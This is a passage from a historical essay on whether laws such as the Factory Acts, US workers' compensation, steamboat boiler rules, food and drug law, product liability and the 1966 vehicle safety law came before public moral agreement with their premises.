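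The 1844 Act brought the disputed premise into the open by limiting the hours of adult women and requiring owners to fence dangerous machinery. The Spectator reported that one speaker in that year's debates conceded that it might be just to protect children and young persons but objected to interference with grown women. He also said that some MPs had voted for a ten-hour clause because they hated manufacturers, and others because they wanted to embarrass the government.

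Parliament put women in the same class as young persons, which let it avoid stating openly that it might limit men's bargains with their employers. The law often limited men's hours anyway, since a mill could not easily run after the women and children had gone home. Some campaigners had wanted this from the start. The Peel Web cites an 1831 resolution in which a public meeting in Leeds predicted that a law restricting hours would bring "many adult males" into employment. Men who wanted jobs therefore had a reason to support a law to protect children.

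Fences protect anyone who works beside the machine, including adult men. If an unfenced machine injured someone, magistrates could fine the owner and the government could pass the money to the victim. *Priestley V. Fowler and the Factory Acts* calls this "penal compensation" and describes it as an attempt to introduce a measure of workmen's compensation through the magistrates' courts. In 1855 owners formed a national association to fight the inspectors' demand that they fence overhead shafts, and in 1856 Parliament relaxed the rule. The limits on children's hours lasted better than the duty to make machinery safe for everyone. This fits the stronger moral support for protecting children, although the cost of fencing would have been reason enough for owners to dislike it.

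Political leaders were still divided over the ten-hour day in 1846. The Spectator listed Peel, Cobden and John Bright as speaking against that year's bill, while Lord John Russell spoke for it and the historian Thomas Macaulay supported an eleven-hour limit. In his *Speech on the Ten-hours Bill*, Macaulay acknowledged that "many gentlemen of great authority" thought the principle unsound. He replied that free trade was right for matters of trade, but the state could step in where health and morals were at stake. The bill failed narrowly, and Parliament passed a Ten Hours Act the following year.

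The opponents had not changed their minds by then, but Dicey's account suggests why the law could pass without them. The free traders had just beaten the landowners over the corn laws, after accusing them of starving the poor to collect higher rents. The landowners could now accuse the mill owners of cruelty over factory hours, and many Tories enjoyed being on the popular side. Humanitarians, workers and resentful landowners could all vote or campaign for the same limit.

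### Why inspectors seldom prosecuted

The inspectors appointed after 1833 found breaches almost everywhere. In *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979), the sociologist W. G. Carson argued that the number of breaches shaped how officials saw them. Treating every breach as a crime would have meant treating much of a respectable and powerful class as criminals. Instead, inspectors came to see most breaches as a regrettable but normal part of running a mill, and prosecuted mainly the owners they considered wilful or persistent. Magistrates reinforced this view by imposing small fines.

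Carson thought the habit had survived into his own time. In an earlier study, he had examined the inspectorate's files on 200 firms in south-east England in the 1960s and counted about 3,800 breaches of factory law. Inspectors had taken only a tiny share of them to court. On this account, Parliament made factory law despite moral disagreement, but the disagreement affected what the law became in practice, because officials treated conduct that Parliament had made criminal as something closer to bad housekeeping.

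The historians Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied in *The Conventionalization of Factory Crime: A Reassessment* (1980) that a shortage of resources could explain the same behaviour. A handful of inspectors had to cover thousands of mills, and each prosecution took days of travel and preparation and might fail. Even an inspector who thought every breach a serious crime and wanted as much compliance as possible would have warned most owners and prosecuted only where it would do the most good. A low number of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence of what the inspectors believed.

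Evidence about the magistrates' impartiality is also mixed. In 1885 a bench in Norfolk refused to fine a miller who had attacked an inspector in his own yard, and held that the assault was justified. But the historian A. E. Peacock, in a 1984 article on prosecutions between 1833 and 1855, found that magistrates convicted in most of the cases inspectors brought. Inspectors may have brought only their strongest cases, so a high conviction rate doesn't prove that the magistrates were impartial. After decades of studying these records, historians still disagree about how biased the magistrates were.

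Evidence from Ontario can partly separate Carson's explanation from Bartrip and Fenn's. The province passed a factory act in 1884, when many countries were copying the British model. Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*, found that its inspectors had wide powers but rarely prosecuted anyone. He agreed that the government gave them far too little money, but argued that this did not fully explain their conduct, because they also held beliefs that made prosecution seem unnecessary. Some thought that careless workers caused most accidents. They trusted employers to meet their responsibilities and accepted normal industrial practice as the standard, even where it was plainly dangerous. They were more willing to believe that women and children needed special protection.

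The last finding is the most useful here because the inspectors accepted the premise behind one part of the Act and doubted the premise behind another, while working for the same government on the same budget. Tucker writes as a critic of capitalism and expected the state to be lenient with employers, so he may have been quick to find ideology in the inspectors' reports. Even so, his evidence makes it harder to believe that resources alone explain the inspectors' conduct.

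Money and moral disagreement are also hard to separate, because the legislature decides how many inspectors to hire. Ontario's government delayed bringing its Act into force until 1886, which let it take credit with workers without needlessly annoying manufacturers. If a government passes a law to satisfy one group and underfunds it to satisfy another, moral disagreement is a cause of the staff shortage, but a historian who finds only the shortage may conclude that morals played no part.

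The economic historian Clark Nardinelli questioned whether the Factory Acts changed much. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), he treated the 1833 Act as something like a tax on employing children. Owners who hired them had to arrange schooling and shorter shifts, so some hired fewer. But Nardinelli argued that child labour in textiles had been declining before the Act because families were earning more and new machines required fewer child helpers. He thought these changes would have reduced child labour in the long run without any law.

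If he is right, the decline of child labour is poor evidence that a law can succeed ahead of moral agreement. The same cause may also have changed moral opinion, since people find it easier to condemn child labour when their own families no longer need the wages. His argument is strongest for the long-term trend. It does not show that the law was useless to children working in 1834, and it does not apply to the fencing of machinery, because a higher family income does not enable workers to put guards on their employer's machines.

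### Workers' compensation in the United States

Under American common law in 1900, an injured worker who wanted compensation had to sue and prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then the employer had three defences:

- Contributory negligence: the worker had also been careless.
- The fellow-servant rule: another employee had caused the accident.
- Assumption of risk: the worker had known about the danger and stayed in the job.

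Fishback and Kantor (2000) estimate in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that the family of a worker killed on the job could expect, on average, only about half a year's earnings in compensation, counting the many families who received nothing.

Under the old law, a careful employer owed an injured worker nothing. Workers' compensation replaced that rule with *no-fault liability*, a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Its moral premise was that an industry should bear the cost of the injuries it regularly causes, even if nobody did anything wrong.

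New York adopted the new premise in a 1910 Act covering eight kinds of dangerous work, including railways, tunnelling and building with steel frames. The commission behind the Act called the existing system "wasteful, uncertain and productive of antagonism" between workers and employers, as quoted by the study-aid site CaseBriefsCo. An injured worker would receive half his average wages, beginning two weeks after the accident. If he died, a dependent widow would receive 1,200 times his daily earnings, up to $3,000. Only a worker's serious and wilful misconduct would release the employer from paying.

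Earl Ives, a railway switchman, was among the first to claim compensation under the Act. The New York Court of Appeals' opinion in *Ives v. South Buffalo Ry. Co.* (1911) records that he was hurt by a necessary risk of his job, could not work for seven weeks and asked for five weeks' compensation. The railway admitted every fact and argued only that the Act was unconstitutional. Two lower courts ruled for Ives, but the Court of Appeals reversed them on 24 March 1911, holding that making a blameless employer pay took his property without due process of law. The judges found the economic arguments for the Act attractive but did not think they could override a right of property.

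In *Ives*, the court had in effect read into the constitution the old moral premise that nobody should pay without fault. In September 1911 the Supreme Court of Washington State considered *Ives* but upheld a compulsory compensation law.

The day after the decision, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York City killed 146 garment workers. The law firm Brandon J. Broderick, in a history of the case, claims that the timing increased pressure for reform and helped produce a constitutional amendment. That is plausible, since the fire was a clear focusing event. But the 1910 Act would not have covered the victims, because garment making was not one of its eight dangerous trades. The fire more directly affected New York's laws on fire exits and factory inspection, which a new state commission proposed over the next few years.

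New York voters approved a constitutional amendment in November 1913, and the legislature passed a new compulsory workers' compensation law the following month. The United States Supreme Court upheld the law in 1917 in *New York Central Railroad v. White*. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to keep the rules of liability unchanged, and that the law gave each side something in return for what it took away. Employers had to pay even when they were not at fault but escaped large jury awards, while workers lost the right to sue but could count on a fixed sum.

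### What each side expected to gain

*The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) shows that forty-three states adopted workers' compensation within about a decade, and argues that it passed so quickly because employers, workers and insurers all expected to benefit.

Employers were losing the protection of the old system. In 1900 seven states had laws limiting the three defences for workers outside the railways, and by 1911 there were twenty-three. State supreme courts heard 154 cases about accidents involving these workers in 1900 and 490 in 1911. In Washington State, the cost of liability insurance more than tripled, to $1.50 for every $100 of payroll, even for a model plant with every safety device. Many employers preferred a higher but predictable cost to the risk of a ruinous verdict. They also recovered some of that cost by paying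 lower wages. Fishback and Kantor found that wage cuts fully offset the new benefits for non-union coal miners and largely offset them for non-union lumber workers, while union members had much smaller wage cuts.

Under workers' compensation, more workers received money after accidents, and they received larger amounts. Total payments rose by 75 to 200 per cent as a share of wages. Even workers who in effect paid for these benefits through lower wages may have been better off, because insurers had been reluctant to sell accident cover to individuals. Families in states with workers' compensation had considerably smaller savings, which suggests that they had previously been saving in case of an accident.

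The law created a market for insurers. Their premiums from workers' compensation rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while their income from employers' liability insurance fell by an estimated $41.5 million.

The three groups had not always agreed. The American Federation of Labor, the main national body of trade unions, at first wanted to remove employers' legal defences and keep workers' right to sue. It changed its position in 1909, after seeing how much of the insurance money went to lawyers and insurers. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed workers' compensation in 1911.

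Private contracts could not have achieved the same result, because courts refused to enforce agreements in which a worker gave up, before any accident, the right to sue. Twenty-eight states had put this rule into statute. American law had therefore already accepted, for this one purpose, the premise that British MPs had disputed in 1844, that the state could override a labour bargain to protect the worker.

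The 1911 negotiations in Ohio, which Fishback and Kantor describe in *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation*, show how little the parties needed to agree on. Employers wanted workers to pay a quarter of the insurance premiums. The unions wanted them to pay nothing and to keep the right to sue after an accident. The governor threatened to veto the unions' bill and then helped write a compromise, under which workers paid a tenth. Because of *Ives*, he and the legislators made the scheme formally voluntary, but an employer who stayed out lost all three of his old defences. To reassure farmers and small manufacturers, they exempted firms with fewer than five workers. The House passed the bill by 83 to 18.

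Unions in Illinois disagreed about workers' compensation. The state federation supported it, but the Chicago federation opposed it because the benefits were small and it believed tougher liability would make employers prevent more accidents. The legislature passed both the compensation bill and Chicago's liability bill, but the governor vetoed the one on liability. Chicago's argument about prevention was reasonable. Fishback and Kantor cite studies which found that after the switch to workers' compensation, fatal accidents fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining, perhaps because accidents in mines cost more to prevent.

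In the review *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, Margo credits Fishback and Kantor's book with showing how misleading it is to describe workers' compensation as a victory of labour and reformers over capital, as historians traditionally had. Their evidence also weakens the claim that law must wait for moral agreement. An employer could support the law to control his costs, a union leader because he thought it just, and an insurer for the premiums. The law is therefore an unusually clear case of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons.

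Moral views may still have mattered. Employers wanted a bargain because legislatures and courts had already begun to make them pay more often, which may have reflected a growing belief that the old rules were unfair. In 1902 Washington State's chief justice limited the assumption-of-risk defence because it let employers break a safety law and escape liability, which is a moral argument as well as a legal one. Reformers also publicised accident statistics and the hardship of victims' families. Fishback and Kantor conclude that reformers had more influence on how generous the laws were than on whether states adopted them. They infer what each group expected mainly from its circumstances and from what its organisations did. Nobody surveyed employers or workers about whether a blameless employer ought to pay.

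The timing and terms of a bargain also depend on who takes part. In Missouri, lawyers who made their living from injury claims helped delay a workers' compensation law for years, and Mississippi did not pass one until 1948. Workers at small firms in Ohio needed compensation as much as anyone else, but legislators traded away their coverage to win votes.

### Child labour and the Act of 1970

Federal child labour law took much longer, although its premise had more support. By 1916 nearly every state had set some minimum age for factory work. That year Congress banned the interstate sale of goods from factories that employed children under fourteen. The Supreme Court struck the ban down by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), and in 1922 it rejected a tax that Congress had designed for the same purpose. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states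 ratified it.

The dispute was largely about who should decide. Opponents argued that the matter belonged to the states or to parents, and many Southern mill owners wanted to keep their cheap labour. In 1924, Massachusetts voters rejected the federal child labour amendment by about three to one, although the state already had a relatively strict law of its own. Treating that vote as a measure of moral opinion would lead to the wrong conclusion that people there approved of child labour.

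Congress finally succeeded in restricting child labour with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which also set a minimum wage and maximum hours. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1941. Opinion polls existed by then, but they are limited evidence of what the public thought about child labour. A reader's comment on the economics site Econlib (2010) quotes a *New York Times* headline from January 1939 about a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent supported the Act's aims, as did 56 per cent of employers. The headline appeared about seven months after the Act passed and calls it the "Wages-Hours Act", so many people were probably answering a question about pay, not children.

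The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave nearly every private employer in the United States a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. It also created a federal agency to set standards and inspect workplaces. Both parties supported it by large margins, after arguing mainly about whether the Department of Labor or an independent board should set the standards. By then few people denied that employers owe workers a reasonably safe workplace, and disputes after 1970 were mostly about whether particular rules were too costly or petty.

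### Applying the three-date test

Several of the dates below are judgements based on debates, letters and votes.

| Law | Enacted | Majority support for the rule | Wide acceptance of the premise | Did law come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentices' health and hours | 1802 | Unknown | Unknown, though legislators accepted it | Possibly, but hardly anyone enforced it |
| Children's hours | 1833 | Probably by the early 1830s | Broad but incomplete by 1833 | Probably not |
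| Women's hours and fencing | 1844 | Unknown | After 1850 | Probably, at least among the governing class |
| New York workers' compensation | 1910, then 1913 | By November 1913 | Unknown | Possibly in 1910, doubtful in 1913 |
| Federal child labour law | 1916, then 1938 | By January 1939 | Probably before 1916 | Probably not |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | 1970 | Probably by 1970 | Well before 1970 | No |

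The 1844 Factory Act is the best candidate for a law that passed before there was agreement on its moral premise and still lasted. Leading politicians and economists still denied the premise two years later, and courts and employers resisted the Act's fencing rules into the 1850s. Yet Parliament kept the Act's limits on women's hours and tightened them in 1847.

Even in this case, whether the law came before public agreement depends on whose agreement counts. Most working men and all women lacked the vote in 1844, and the crowds at ten-hour meetings suggest that many factory workers accepted the premise long before Parliament did. The law came first by Dicey's narrow definition of public opinion, but it may have come after public agreement if the mill workers of Lancashire and Yorkshire are counted.

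## Did consumer protection law run ahead of public morals?

The factory laws governed people who had at least made an agreement with each other. Consumer protection went further by making businesses responsible for the safety of strangers, such as a passenger sleeping above a boiler or a woman whose friend had bought her a drink. Between 1838 and 1966, American and British lawmakers abandoned, one product at a time, the older view that customers should look after themselves and that businesses would take care anyway in order to keep them.

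### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes the historian John G. Burke's summary of the old premise that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". Self-interest often failed to guarantee it on the western rivers of the United States. Captains kept up steam while passengers boarded, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, the exposed iron overheated, and the boiler burst, usually at or near the dock.

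Congress had several chances to act before it did. In 1824 an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, and a bill failed after leaving committee. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved several popular theories, and in 1836 offered Congress a draft bill requiring pressure tests and a minimum thickness of iron. Presidents Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren both asked for legislation.

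The explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838 finally moved Congress to act. *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) puts the dead at 81, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. Two months later the *Pulaski* sank off the Carolinas after its boiler burst. Legislators and their friends travelled by steamboat too, and Brockmann quotes a contemporary who described Southern members of Congress looking "sad and solemn" because they had friends aboard. The same writer said the nation must "shake off its apathy".

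The Act that Congress passed in July 1838 left out nearly all of the Institute's advice. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers was barred from serving. But the owner paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boiler, and the Act did not say what made a boiler fit for use. Owners could take their boats to whichever inspector was easiest to please. The Act otherwise relied on the courts. Any explosion counted as evidence of negligence in a suit for damages, and a captain, pilot or engineer whose carelessness caused a death could face trial for manslaughter.

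By 1840 a Senate committee was asking the U.S. Congress for "some more effective legislation". In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents reviewed the Act and reported that juries would not convict men of manslaughter for simple negligence. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, cites the Commissioner's count of 18 prosecutions in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and six of the nine convicted men had their penalties wholly or partly remitted. These jurors resemble the ones Devlin described, who set a law aside because they disagreed with how it assigned blame. Inspectors also depended on owners for their fees, which would have made them a poor safeguard even if the whole country had agreed about the duty to passengers.

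In 1852 Congress shifted most of the work of enforcing steamboat safety from juries to inspectors. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw local inspectors on fixed salaries, who licensed engineers and pilots and had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Officials could not issue a passenger steamboat's papers until the boat complied. The supervising inspectors could also make rules as a board, and they began before the Act took effect. They required spark arresters on wood-burning boats and notices in every stateroom explaining where the life preservers were. In March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors suspended pilots who had failed to sound their bells and whistles every two minutes in fog. They kept the suspensions short because the rules were new, but promised to be harsher next time.

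According to Treasury figures, accidents killed 1,571 people in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it, but Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which reported nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors did when both were counting. *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before Congress acted. Langlois and colleagues' data imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the figure of 700 is probably inflated or includes other waters and other kinds of accident.

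Their data also allow for the growth in traffic. The table averages their yearly rates for boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 23.8 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 | 22.1 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 1848–52 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 1853–57 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1858–60 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Both rates fell by more than half after 1838, but travel was already getting safer, and the researchers found no separate effect of the first Act in their statistical model. They did find one for the second. In 1853 boilers burst at less than a quarter of the rate expected from the earlier trend. By 1860 the actual rate was 58 per cent of the expected one, so the law's estimated effect had shrunk. The researchers found no effect when they tested false starting dates of 1848 and 1850, which makes it less likely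 that they had mistaken a gradual improvement for an effect of the Act. However, better pumps and gauges came into use at about the same time, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report explaining why boilers burst.

A sceptical essay in the Claremont Review of Books argues that boat owners always had good reason to protect their customers from explosions but did not know how, so the government's useful contribution was research. That explains part of the improvement, but the boats still needed inspectors in 1852, sixteen years after the Franklin Institute published its main findings.

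Historians disagree about whether moral opinion had changed. Burke thought that Americans before the steamboat believed government "might act benevolently but never restrictively", and that the explosions changed their minds. A Harvard student paper, *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), also stresses doubts about interfering with private property. Mashaw finds the evidence for this rather weak, since hardly anyone in Congress questioned its power to pass either Act. White argues that Americans still disliked regulation in general but made an exception for steamboats because they feared sudden, random death. If White is right, Congress regulated steamboats without any new moral consensus.

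Steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose the 1852 Act, while western owners wanted government to pay for inspection and license the engineers. A year after the law took effect, the board claimed that many of the law's old enemies were now "amongst its strongest friends". The board had an interest in saying so, but it also reported that owners of exempt boats were asking for inspections. The law had a clearer effect on later lawmaking. A correspondent of Scientific American wanted a similar law to prevent other boiler explosions, and in 1874 a Senate committee cited the steamboat Acts as proof that Congress could regulate transport between states.

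### Food and drugs

Congress replaced the old rule for food and medicine, "let the buyer beware", in three steps. From 1906 sellers had to be honest about what they sold, from 1938 makers had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked.

The first of these premises was not new. In 1879 Peter Collier, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, called for the speedy punishment of men willing "to endanger the health of unsuspecting purchasers", according to a history published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A legislator introduced the first broad bill that year. The FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* counts nearly 100 bills before one passed, and EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* counts about 160. EBSCO blames the earlier bills' failure on a coalition of Democrats who wanted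 to leave the matter to the states and Republicans who were protecting established businesses.

The best-known campaigner was Collier's successor, Harvey Wiley, who fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers to see whether they fell ill. The volunteers soon became known as the Poison Squad. Women's clubs lobbied for a law, and the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed fraudulent medicines. The focusing event came early in 1906, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the country with its account of the Chicago meat-packing plants. Sinclair had written it to win sympathy for the workers. President Theodore Roosevelt, whom the historian James Harvey Young calls a latecomer to the cause, then used his influence to make sure Congress passed the bill before it adjourned.

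Young's essay for the FDA groups the causes under seven words beginning with C, which include competition as well as crusading and catastrophe. Honest manufacturers were losing sales to rivals who sold cheaper, adulterated goods, and a national law would protect the honest manufacturers as well as their customers.

The Act of 1906 is best understood as lagging behind public morals. Nobody polled the public, but the Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 4 and the House by 241 to 17, and almost no one had defended selling poison under a false label. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The Pure Food and Drug Act* traces congressional inquiries into drug purity back to the 1840s. The serious disputes were about federal power and commercial advantage. The failure of earlier bills is therefore a poor guide to moral opinion, as is the Massachusetts vote of 1924 on child labour.

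The Act was narrow. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients, but not false claims that the medicine could cure cancer. Agres records in *100 Years* that Congress prohibited false therapeutic claims the following year. Even then, prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, so they could not convict a seller who believed in his worthless cure.

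The second step was more contentious. In 1933, reformers introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Act. According to the legal history *§2.3 Act of 1938*, one revised version died after debate, and the next, introduced in 1935, widened the definitions of a drug and of adulteration. These bills did not require companies to prove a new drug safe before selling it. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began to sell Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a useful antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and had tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for safety. The elixir killed 107 people by Agres's count, many of them children.

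No law required the company to test the product. The FDA could seize it only because of its name, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one contained none. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." His statement closely matched the old premise, since the company had met a legitimate demand, broken no rule it knew of, and not foreseen the result.

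The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, usually sixty days. The disaster sped up a stalled bill and also led to this requirement, which is now what people chiefly remember about the Act. The order of events suggests that many people accepted the premise behind the requirement within a few months, at about the same time as Congress. The law was probably ahead of the drug industry but not of the public.

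The thalidomide disaster helped pass a stricter American drug law. Doctors outside the United States prescribed the sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had repeatedly refused to accept the manufacturer's evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was in trouble. In July the *Washington Post* reported what Kelsey had done, and in October Congress passed the bill without a dissenting vote. It required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and it ended the rule that let them sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

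But thalidomide did work as a sedative. It was unsafe, and the 1938 Act already let Kelsey keep it off the market. Kefauver's allies had wanted a rule against ineffective drugs before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, and Congress used the public's alarm about an unsafe drug to pass one. This is the closest federal drug law came to running ahead of public opinion, and hardly anyone objected. The main criticism came later from economists. Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and had done little to remove useless ones. His estimate is controversial, but even critics of the amendments who accept it rarely argue that a company should be free to sell a medicine that does nothing.

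### Product liability

While legislatures were regulating boats and medicines, judges changed the rules for nearly everything else. Under the old rule, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to people he had contracted with. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected a claim by a mail-coach driver who was lamed when his badly maintained coach broke down, because the man responsible for maintaining it had contracted with the Postmaster General, not with the driver. Scientific American's *Pratt's Steam Boiler Explosion* gave the layman's version of this view. The writer thought the maker of a cheap boiler was no more to blame for an explosion than the maker of a tea-kettle that burst because someone had tied down its lid, though he also wanted the city to employ boiler inspectors.

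In 1916 the New York Court of Appeals heard the case of Donald MacPherson, who had bought a Buick from a dealer. The wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. MacPherson had no contract with Buick, which would normally have barred his claim, but New York already made an exception for products that were dangerous by nature, such as poisons. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the exception covered anything reasonably certain to endanger life "when negligently made". That included cars, and eventually almost every product. The same court had struck down workers' compensation in *Ives* five years earlier. Its ruling for MacPherson didn't contradict *Ives*, because Buick had been careless and the court was still not imposing liability without fault.

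The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue said that she had found a decomposing snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, bought by a friend, after drinking some of it. The Lords decided by three to two that, if her story was true, the manufacturer had owed her a duty of care. Lord Atkin turned the biblical command to love one's neighbour into a legal duty not to injure people whom one could reasonably foresee harming. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, asked where such liability would stop and quoted an earlier judge who thought it "little short of outrageous". The manufacturer died before the trial and the parties settled, so no court ever decided whether her story was true.

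Judges in California went further. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor argued, in an opinion that no colleague joined, that a bottler should pay a waitress injured when a defective bottle exploded in her hand, even if the bottler had not been careless. He reasoned that the maker was in the best position to prevent such accidents and could spread their cost over all its customers. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), he persuaded the whole court. A piece of wood had flown out of the home workshop tool William Greenman was using and struck him on the forehead. The court held that a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, and that the injured person need not prove negligence. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, published a similar rule as a model, and most states adopted it within about a decade.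 New York's voters had needed to amend their constitution to obtain this kind of no-fault liability for workers.

Courts could do this without a public vote for several reasons. Each decision formally settled a dispute between two parties, so opponents had no bill to campaign against. The judges moved in small steps and presented each one as an application of older law. Cardozo wrote that the principle stayed the same while the things it covered changed. Traynor drew on decades of cases in which courts had stretched the law of warranty to help people made ill by bad food. A legislature that disliked the result could reverse it, but somebody would have had to organise a majority to side with careless manufacturers. Legislative silence is therefore weak evidence of consent. Waldron argues that a disputed statute deserves respect because each side had an equal say in making it, but that reason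 does not apply to a rule that nobody voted on.

Atkin denied that he was leading opinion. He wrote that negligence law rests on "a general public sentiment of moral wrongdoing for which the offender must pay", and he may well have been right about the maker of a contaminated drink. Juries had also found for MacPherson and Greenman, although jurors apply the law as a judge explains it, and neither verdict can show what most people thought. *MacPherson* and *Donoghue* probably brought the law into line with what ordinary people already believed about carelessness. But the rule in *Greenman* also made manufacturers liable when they had taken every reasonable precaution, and there is no good evidence that the American public thought they should be by 1963.

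The no-fault premise also had less lasting success. From the late 1970s many state legislatures limited product claims, and in 1998 the American Law Institute published a new model rule. The rule kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, but it generally required people injured by a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which comes close to proving carelessness. Britain adopted no-fault liability for defective products only in 1987, by statute, to carry out a European directive.

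### The vehicle safety law of 1966

For decades, American road safety campaigns had focused on drivers and roads. Weingroff (2021) notes in *A Moment in Time* that the car industry had supported this work. When Congress began to consider standards for vehicles, the big manufacturers argued that bad driving and poor roads caused the accidents, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The new premise was that designers should expect drivers to make mistakes and build cars in which people could survive them.

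Opinion polls from the period show how strongly people associated accidents with drivers. Gallup later recalled that in 1939 large majorities supported drivers' tests, speed limits and vehicle inspections, and as many as 95 per cent wanted drunken drivers to lose their licences. In a 1957 Gallup survey reported by the Marist Poll, 47 per cent of Americans named speeding as the cause of most highway accidents, 26 per cent named drunk driving and 25 per cent named carelessness.

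These polls measure what people thought caused crashes, not whether they thought a car should protect its occupants in one. A person could blame the speeding driver and still think the steering column should not go through his chest. The polls show that the old premise was common less than ten years before the Act, but not that the public had considered and rejected the new one.

In April 1966 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a claim that General Motors should have given a car better protection against side impacts. It ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that a manufacturer had no duty to make a car safe to crash in, because collisions were not part of its intended purpose. Within five months Congress passed a statute that took the opposite view, when even judges had not agreed on the question. In 1968 another appeals court declined to follow *Evans* in a case about the steering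 column of a Chevrolet Corvair.

The pressure for the Act came from doctors and engineers who studied crash injuries, from a few senators, and from a young lawyer, Ralph Nader. His *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused the manufacturers of sacrificing safety to style, with the Corvair as its first example. The focusing event was a scandal rather than any single crash. The press discovered that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised to him before Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee. By then senators were asking for more than the administration had offered. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), the administration had expected Congress to object to its bill, but senators instead complained that the bill required no new safety features before the 1970 models. The Senate passed the vehicle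 safety law by 76 to 0 and the House by 371 to 0.

According to *Automobile Safety*, the first standards covered door latches, dual brakes, padded dashboards and impact-absorbing steering columns. Congress later gave the regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the power to order recalls. Common Dreams (2016) gives the death rate in 1966 as 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles, and by 2014 it was about 1.1.

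The Claremont essay objects that the rate had fallen about as fast in the thirty years before the agency existed. The National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce support this for the period as a whole, but the decline had slowed by the end of it. The rate fell by only 8 per cent between 1957 and 1967, then by 39 per cent between 1967 and 1977. We would expect this pattern if the standards worked and their effect grew as new cars replaced old ones. Better roads and the lower speed limit of 1974 must also account for some of the improvement.

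On the three-date test, the 1966 law is the strongest candidate in this group for a statute that came before wide acceptance of its premise. NHTSA later surveyed the public and found that people believed government should require manufacturers to improve safety features, but the survey does not show when they came to believe this. The bill passed easily, which suggests that many people were already willing to be persuaded.

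### Few firms, little asked of the public

In all four cases the duty fell on a fairly small number of businesses. Passengers, patients and drivers paid for the stronger boiler or the drug trial through higher prices, but they didn't have to change their habits or admit to having done wrong. A law of this kind needs less moral agreement because it needs the co-operation of few people. American regulators met much more resistance when they later tried to change what motorists themselves did, through seat-belt use laws and the ignition interlock.

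The same arrangement makes these laws hard to pass. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that when a law benefits everyone a little and costs a few firms a lot, the firms will fight it while most of the beneficiaries barely notice. Somebody has to rouse the public, and a disaster or scandal makes that much easier. This helps explain why Congress acted only after the *Moselle*, the elixir and the detectives, even where few people disputed that the victims deserved protection.

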